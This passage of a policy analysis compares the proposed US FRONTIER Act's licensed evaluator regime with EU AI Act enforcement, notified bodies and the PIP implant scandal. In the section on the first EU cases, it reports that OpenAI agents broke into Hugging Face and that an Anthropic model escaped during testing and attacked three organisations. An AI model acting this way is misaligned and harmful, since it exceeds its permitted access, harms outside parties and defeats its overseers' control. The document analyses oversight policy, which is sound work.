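If the evidence remains inconclusive, the model stays available. The bill gives the government better information and a way to intervene, but officials must still justify stopping a release. Unlike a requirement for approval before release, the emergency power could apply during training.

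### Immunity for licensed IVOs

The bill would protect an IVO from lawsuits over losses from a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed while licensed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by "willful misconduct". The bill takes its definition of that term from the law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. The misconduct must be intentional, have no legal or factual justification, and disregard a known or obvious risk that makes harm very likely.

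An injured person would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. The claimant could not obtain documents from the IVO until a judge had ruled on any early motion to dismiss, although the best evidence of misconduct would usually be in the IVO's files. An IVO that had followed the law and the Under Secretary's guidance could not be liable.

Suppose an IVO carelessly skipped its tests of a model that criminals then used to shut down hospitals across the country. Patients could not sue the IVO for carelessness. The hospitals could not recover their financial losses from the IVO even if it had made up the test results, because the exception doesn't cover property or money.

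Some protection is reasonable, because IVOs facing unlimited liability might refuse to work for the largest developers. But that doesn't justify immunity for fraud. Congress could preserve claims for deliberate falsehoods that cause financial losses, perhaps with a cap, without putting honest IVOs at risk of bankruptcy.

The risk of losing its licence would then be an IVO's main reason to be careful. The bill forbids an IVO from knowingly misrepresenting facts, but the civil penalties for violations apply to developers. Criminal laws against lying to the government might still apply to a dishonest IVO. This clause would give no immunity to a firm that did only the compliance audit, so that firm could face greater legal risk for a narrower job.

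The bill makes specialist subcontractors "stand in the place of" the IVO and applies the same duties to them, but it does not expressly extend the IVO's immunity to them. A small biosecurity group might refuse to test a model until Congress clarified whether it had the same protection.

### What counts as acceptable risk?

The IVO mainly assesses whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill defines risk as acceptable when it has been mitigated enough that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh it, given the probability and size of both.

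Officials already regulate drugs this way, accepting dangerous side effects if a drug saves enough lives. A model that can find software flaws might help defenders prevent more attacks than criminals could launch with it, and a rule that considered only the attacks could ban it for no gain. A fixed limit on the probability of catastrophe would be clearer, but nobody can measure that probability well enough to enforce such a limit.

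A very profitable or useful model could pass with very poor safeguards. Suppose a model brings $20 billion of benefits a year and has a 10% yearly chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, half the benefits, so on a simple reading of the definition, the developer has done enough.

Suppose a new safeguard would cost $10 million and halve the chance of disaster. It would prevent $5 billion of expected harm a year, five hundred times its cost. The definition wouldn't require the safeguard, because the model passes without it. Courts deciding whether someone was careless often compare the cost of an extra precaution with the harm it would prevent, and that test would require the safeguard.

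The people who benefit may also not be the ones who are harmed. A patient who takes a risky drug gets its benefits, but someone killed with an AI-designed weapon may never have used the model. The bill doesn't specify how an IVO should weigh one person's profit against another's life, or whether a catastrophe should count as worse than many small harms that add up to the same total.

Two competent IVOs could therefore reach opposite conclusions from identical test results because one expected larger benefits. Developers would have the best information about those benefits and a strong incentive to be optimistic. Regulations could require IVOs to publish their assumptions and show how their conclusions would change under less favourable ones. A better standard would also require any precaution whose safety benefit clearly exceeded its cost, even if the model's total benefits were enormous.

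### An office without a budget

The bill creates the Under Secretary's post in a single line of its definitions. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the official, whereas the president nominates the department's other under secretaries and the Senate confirms them. A quick appointment could help in an emergency, but the official might be less independent than one confirmed by the Senate.

The earlier draft assigned most of this work to CAISI, the existing American institute. The draft authorised $100 million a year for three years and let CAISI pay technical experts above normal government rates. The FRONTIER Act does not mention CAISI, authorises no money for the new office and gives it no special hiring powers. The office could charge large developers a fee, but only to cover the cost of registration. Congress could fund the office separately, and the Secretary might lend it CAISI's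 staff, but the bill guarantees neither.

Within 180 days, the office would have to write rules on safety frameworks, on IVO licences, and on which changes to models and frameworks are significant. It would also have to set up secure systems for reports of incidents and catastrophic risks. The office itself would first have to be created, and even an agency with experienced staff would struggle to meet those deadlines.

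Delay would matter because the provisions would take effect at different times. The bill sets no later start date for its ban on state laws, so the ban would presumably apply at once. Large developers would have a year to publish federal frameworks and hire compliance auditors. The IVO requirement would not begin until a year after the first suitable IVO received a licence.

If the bill became law on 1 January 2027 and the office issued its first licence a year later, existing very large developers would not need an IVO until January 2029. If the office never issued a licence, the requirement would never begin, but states would still have lost their power to demand similar audits. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, a supporter quoted by Trahan, wants state laws to remain in force until the federal replacements are ready. That change would also give the federal government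 a reason to meet its deadlines.

### A threshold that only goes up

The Under Secretary could raise but not lower the 10^26-operation threshold. The same section of the bill directs the Under Secretary to account for more efficient algorithms and to set thresholds that cover the models presenting catastrophic risk. Because algorithms keep improving, covering those models may require a lower threshold.

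In December 2026, Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Those models would fall outside the bill's definition of a frontier model.

A developer needs only one model above the threshold to count as a frontier developer, so Anthropic might still have to publish a framework and hire an IVO. But the framework and the reports it must publish at release have to cover only its frontier models. The Secretary could not directly order it to stop using a model just below the computing power threshold, even if that model were more dangerous. The clause preventing other federal restrictions would not apply to that model either, so officials might return to export controls.

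A computing threshold that the Under Secretary cannot lower gives small companies certainty. Rep. Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor quoted by Obernolte, argues that the bill should spare startups unnecessary federal rules. But the spending and revenue tests already exempt small companies from audits, so if the Under Secretary could lower the threshold, a startup that crossed it would face only the lighter reporting duties and the possibility of an emergency order. Congress could also cover any model that reached a defined level of dangerous ability, regardless of its training compute, although someone would have to test models to know which qualified.

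### Anthropic's draft and OpenAI's support

OpenAI has endorsed the FRONTIER Act, even though it would almost certainly need an IVO under the bill. The company would also benefit from having one national standard in place of several state laws, and from a safety test that counts its models' benefits. Its endorsement is better evidence that large developers can accept the bill than that the bill would make them safe.

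In October 2026, Politico published a different proposal that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Evaluators would register with the government but would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Next Web reported that safety advocates thought the proposal weaker than the main bill before Congress. They also objected that it would override some state laws. Anthropic replied that it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

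| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's leaked draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | IVOs need a licence, which the government can revoke | Evaluators register and need no licence |
| Who can stop a model | The Secretary of Commerce, with court review after a final order | A court, if the government proves its case |
| State laws | Overrides state duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting | Would override some state laws; Anthropic promised to revise the wording |

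Registration has an advantage over licensing because evaluators could start work without waiting for an unfunded office to approve their plans. A temporary licence would also let evaluators with a good record start work while officials examined their competence more fully.

The court requirement would protect developers from a Secretary who acted on weak evidence or for political reasons. Anthropic has particular reason to want that protection after the restrictions on its model in June. But an AI agent attacking computer networks could do great damage while lawyers prepared a case, even if a judge agreed to hear it urgently. Congress could let the Secretary stop a model immediately and require a judge to review the evidence within a few days. The order would then take effect as quickly as under the FRONTIER Act, but the developer would not have to wait up to 45 days for an independent decision.

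## The European Union: outside evaluators, notified bodies and the AI Office

The European Union can already force a frontier model off the market, a power the FRONTIER Act would give the US Secretary of Commerce. This power comes from the AI Act, a 2024 law with two separate assessment processes. In one, private certifiers called notified bodies check some high-risk AI systems before sale, but they do not certify frontier models. In the other, developers of the most capable models assess their own models, and the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises them.

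The law distinguishes a model from a system, which is a product built around a model for a particular use, such as ranking job applicants. A notified body may certify a hospital device that contains a frontier model, but the certificate covers only the device's medical purpose and is not evidence about whether the model could help someone attack a power grid.

| | High-risk AI system | General-purpose model with systemic risk |
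|---|---|---|
| Example | Software that identifies people by their faces | A frontier model |
| Who assesses it | The provider or, for some systems, a notified body | The developer, usually with outside evaluators if it follows the Code of Practice |
| What the provider needs before sale | A declaration of conformity, plus a certificate if a notified body is compulsory | No certificate or approval |
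| Main supervisor | National authorities, or the AI Office for some systems | The AI Office |
| When the duties apply | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |

### The developer's duties

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training used more than 10^25 operations. This threshold is a tenth of the one in Illinois and in the FRONTIER Act, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would fall under the European duties but not the American ones.

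The Commission can also designate a less heavily trained model. Its Scientific Panel of independent experts can prompt a designation by sending an alert, which a simple majority of the panel must support, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. An alert also lets the Commission demand documents or evaluate the model.

Article 55 of the Act, reproduced in RGPD's *Article 55*, sets extra duties for developers of these models. They must:

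- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, sale or use;
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay; and
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires an outside evaluator, but Article 55 doesn't. Independent experts drafted the code, and developers may choose whether to sign it.

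### Outside evaluators under the Code

A signatory to the Code promises to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test its model for systemic risks, in addition to running its own tests. The Code allows two exceptions.

A developer doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already been through the Code's process. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, this depends partly on comparable benchmark scores. A smaller version of an existing model could qualify, but a new flagship that scores much higher should not. Benchmarks can miss differences between models, since two might get the same score on a biology exam even though only one can plan a laboratory procedure.

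A developer is also excused if it cannot find a qualified evaluator after a reasonable search. The Code's example of a reasonable search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. A developer that uses this exception has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Because there are so few capable evaluators, the exception could apply fairly often. A developer could also make its search more likely to fail by offering terms that good evaluators refuse, so the AI Office should ask to see the terms as well as the public call.

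An evaluator is qualified if it has relevant expertise and follows strict security and confidentiality rules, as Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises. Academic or professional experience can count as expertise. No public body has to register or accredit the evaluator, so the developer is the first to judge its competence.

The Code has stronger provisions on access. Evaluators should get the model version with the fewest safeguards, its chain of thought and, where they need it, information about its internal activity. The developer may not store or analyse test inputs and outputs without the evaluators' permission, which makes it harder to train its next model on the test. The Code partly overlaps with AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, but it binds the developer instead of the evaluator.

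A signatory must send the AI Office a safety and security report by the time it releases the model. The report describes the developer's tests, safeguards and reasons for considering the risk acceptable. It also includes any available reports from outside evaluators, or explains why there were none. The developer can release the model without waiting for the AI Office to reply.

Suppose a developer sends the AI Office the results of the invented trial of 200 novices, in which the measured gain was below the developer's limit but the true gain could have been well above it. If the developer's framework ignores the margin of error, the developer can release the model that day. If the AI Office thinks the trial was too small, it has to act after the release.

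### What following the Code proves

Following the Code is a recognised way for a developer to show that it complies with Article 55, but the Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Signing is even weaker evidence, because it is only a promise to follow the Code. A customer who knows that a company has signed still doesn't know whether the company ran good tests or what the results were.

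European harmonised standards, which official standards bodies write at the Commission's request, would have a stronger effect. Under Article 55, a developer that meets such a standard is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. The Commission would have to show that the developer had broken the law despite meeting the standard.

The Commission must assess whether codes of practice cover the duties in the Act, and publish its view of their adequacy. This is a judgement about the text of the Code, so it doesn't confirm any company's test results. Under the Code, each developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk but must justify them. A developer could therefore follow the Code and still choose a risk limit that the AI Office considers too high.

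Developers can comply without signing the Code, but they then have to convince the Commission that their own methods are adequate, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Extracts from the Commission's list on the website AI for Less Suffering show that Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed. Anthropic also signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright rules. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. It still has to meet Article 55, but it hasn't promised to use outside evaluators.

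### From a question to a recall

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties through the AI Office since 2 August 2026. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, lists the main powers. The Commission added procedures in July.

| Power | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Demand documents and answers | It must state what it wants and why |
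| Evaluation | Test the model or appoint independent experts to do so | The documents are insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk |
| Measures | Require the developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The measure is necessary and appropriate |
| Interim measures | Act urgently, including by keeping a model off the market | A risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a violation |
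| Fines | Charge up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | The developer first gets a chance to answer |

The maximum fine for a developer with €20 billion in turnover is €600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. Under the AI Act, the Commission may "request" a recall, and it can fine a developer that refuses. A developer that runs its model on its own computers can comply within hours. If a developer has published the weights, a recall can stop new downloads from official sites but can't remove the copies people already have.

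*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires the European Commission to specify the access it wants and set a deadline in its decision to evaluate a model. The Commission can ask for access to source code, weights and the computers that host the model, and for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. Anthropic voluntarily gave METR similar access in October 2026.

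The Commission can also make the developer turn off logs of what officials do with the model, which prevents the developer from learning the tests and preparing its next model for them. The Commission may set minimum connection speeds, and the regulation forbids constraints that materially impede the evaluation, so the developer can't satisfy an access order with a deliberately slow connection.

The Commission can choose independent experts from a standing list, appoint them directly from its Scientific Panel, or hire them through public procurement. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer. It must also consider the expert's contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months, and any earlier evaluations the expert did for the Commission.

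The Commission has to weigh these factors, but none of them automatically disqualifies an evaluator. A strict ban would exclude many of the people who know how to test frontier models, since the leading evaluators regularly work with developers. METR, for example, works for the AI Office and also with OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission could reduce the conflict of interest by using METR's methods but giving the testing to a team with no current ties to the developer.

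The developer can object to an expert but can't veto the appointment. The Commission may end the appointment if the objection clearly proves that the expert doesn't meet the legal criteria. The EU's arrangement is closer to Gujarat's reformed system than those in Illinois or the FRONTIER Act are, because the assessed company doesn't choose the assessor. However, the regulation doesn't require random selection or repeat checks.

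Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The developer can then see the documents behind the findings, with business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see unredacted versions if they agree not to share them.

The Commission can impose interim measures before formal proceedings begin. The article that creates these measures doesn't limit how long they last, whereas a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act would lapse after 45 days. A fixed limit would protect developers better, and the Commission could renew a measure if the danger continued.

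### The first cases

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk also got questions about Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

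That summer's intrusions soon became the main test of the new powers. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI case from a company blog post, according to 高's report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026).

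On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier warned that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The Commission's public mention of a recall in connection with particular incidents is new, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating both companies. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), they had provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. The Office is therefore asking about outside evaluators even though Article 55 doesn't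 mention them.

Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that by early December the Commission was preparing formal proceedings, which could open that month or be delayed until January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

Some lawyers doubt that the AI Act covers the two intrusions, because both happened during tests and the Act exempts research. The people who spoke to Bloomberg thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 partly supports this view, because it requires developers to address risks from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use.

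The Commission's case would be strongest for a model that was already on the market when it escaped, because the developer would clearly have had duties for it. For an unreleased model, the exemption may well protect the developer. The AI Office would then have no power over some of the most dangerous tests until the company put the model on the market. Legislators could close this gap by keeping the exemption for ordinary research but removing it once a model can reach computers outside the company.

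Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the AI Office's evaluation unit in July, an eighth of the 288 testers in the earlier example of six developers. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

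The Scientific Panel has 60 members, most of them academics, who serve renewable 24-month terms, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. It held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, would advise the AI Office on testing. These experts can help the Office decide what to test and how, but members with university jobs can't replace a large permanent testing team.

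### How notified bodies work

Notified bodies have certified products such as medical devices, lifts and pressure equipment in Europe for decades. Under the AI Act they will also assess some high-risk AI systems. Providers of most stand-alone systems on the Act's high-risk list, such as hiring software, will check their own compliance without a notified body. Providers of biometric systems will need one unless they have fully applied the relevant harmonised standards. AI in products such as medical devices will follow the assessment procedure in the law on that product.

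A certifier becomes a notified body in several steps:

1. It applies to a "notifying authority" in its own country and names the kinds of AI system it wants to assess. It usually attaches an accreditation certificate.
2. The authority checks its competence, independence, security and liability insurance. A notified body may not advise the companies it assesses or help design their systems.
3. The authority notifies the Commission and the other member states, which have two weeks to object if the certifier is accredited and two months if it is not.
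4. If nobody objects, the certifier can start work, and its certificates count throughout the EU.

The national authority then monitors the notified body and can restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation. The Commission can investigate if it doubts a body's competence, and can withdraw the designation itself if the member state doesn't act.

The provider normally chooses and pays the notified body, so the commercial pressure is the same as in Illinois. But the AI Act makes it harder to shop for a lenient assessor. An applicant must declare that it hasn't made the same application to another notified body. A rejected provider can still apply elsewhere, but a notified body must tell the others when it refuses, suspends or withdraws approval of a provider's quality system.

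### The omnibus law and its delays

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attribute the change to delays in technical standards and in national systems for assessing conformity, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which office would be their single contact point for market surveillance, but only eight had reportedly done so by March 2026.

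| Subject | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Enforcement against developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

*EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a guide for businesses, gives the new date for stand-alone systems, and Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives the date for products. The amending law, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also lets certifiers apply once for designation under both the AI Act and a product law, if the product law allows a single application. Notified bodies that already work under those product laws have until 28 January 2028 to apply under the AI Act.

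The omnibus also joins the two chains when a developer builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model. The AI Office generally supervises such a system. If the system also needs a third-party assessment, the Commission must give the work to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf. This might happen if OpenAI sold a facial identification system based on one of its own models. The developer would pay the notified body directly, but the Commission could take the work away at once if the body did it badly.

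The notified body would still assess only the facial identification system. It would not certify that the underlying model posed an acceptable risk of cyberattacks.

### The PIP breast implants

The best-known failure of this kind of certification involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. Several hundred thousand women worldwide received PIP implants. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified the company's quality system.

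TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It didn't examine the company's business records or have the implants tested. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, admitted that he had told staff to hide the unapproved silicone from TÜV. French officials discovered the fraud in 2010, and a court later sent Mas to prison.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her implants removed, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that inspecting PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or inspect business records. But if the body had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps needed to fulfil its duties.

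The Court also confirmed that the certification rules were meant to protect patients as well as to let products circulate, but it left each country's law to determine when a patient could claim damages from a careless notified body. Schmitt lost in Germany because nothing had given TÜV reason to suspect PIP. In 2021, however, an appeal court in Paris found that TÜV had been negligent over the same fraud.

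European law on medical devices now requires notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. The AI Act requires periodic audits of a provider's quality system and allows additional tests, but its assessment procedure doesn't require unannounced visits. The notified body can ask for training data and, if other methods have failed, for access to the model itself. It could use these powers to find a hidden problem, but the PIP case shows that a certifier might not use a power unless the law requires it to.

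### Should notified bodies assess frontier models?

Legislators could extend the system by requiring a notified body's certificate before a developer releases a model with systemic risk. The main attraction is that someone outside the company would have to reach a conclusion before release. At present, the AI Office may not receive a safety report until the day the public gets the model. Notified bodies would also supply more staff for assessments at the developers' expense, and the EU already has procedures for designating and monitoring these bodies and removing bad ones.

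The most serious objection to having notified bodies certify frontier models is that there is no standard for what a model must achieve. European standards were late even for high-risk systems with much narrower uses. Without a standard, a notified body would probably check the developer's procedures and paperwork, roughly as TÜV did at the breast implant maker PIP.

Existing notified bodies also have little experience with the dangers of frontier models. A firm that certifies pacemakers may understand medical software well but have nobody who can judge whether a model helps with biological weapons. Groups such as SecureBio could apply for designation, but there are few of them, and they would need the insurance, administration and independence that the AI Act requires.

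Certificates for high-risk systems can last four or five years, and a frontier developer might release more than a dozen major models in that time. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, so a notified body might have to start a new assessment before it had finished assessing the previous model.

National designation is another weakness, because if one country set low standards, its notified bodies could still certify models for the whole EU. Carmakers could similarly choose a convenient authority for type approval before the emissions scandal. A mistake about a frontier model could harm people in every member state, so the Commission has a good reason to designate these assessors itself.

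The Commission can already get most of the benefit by appointing independent experts to evaluate models. It chooses the experts, tells them what to examine and can demand much deeper access than a developer would normally offer. A levy on developers could pay for more evaluations without letting them choose the assessor. The AI Office could start evaluating models before release if developers agreed to give it early access, as OpenAI did with the UK institute.

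Notified bodies could take on narrower work sooner. Existing certifiers know how to inspect physical security, access controls and incident procedures, and a data centre changes more slowly than a model. If the EU gave them this work, it should require unannounced visits from the start and have the Commission assign each job, as in the omnibus.
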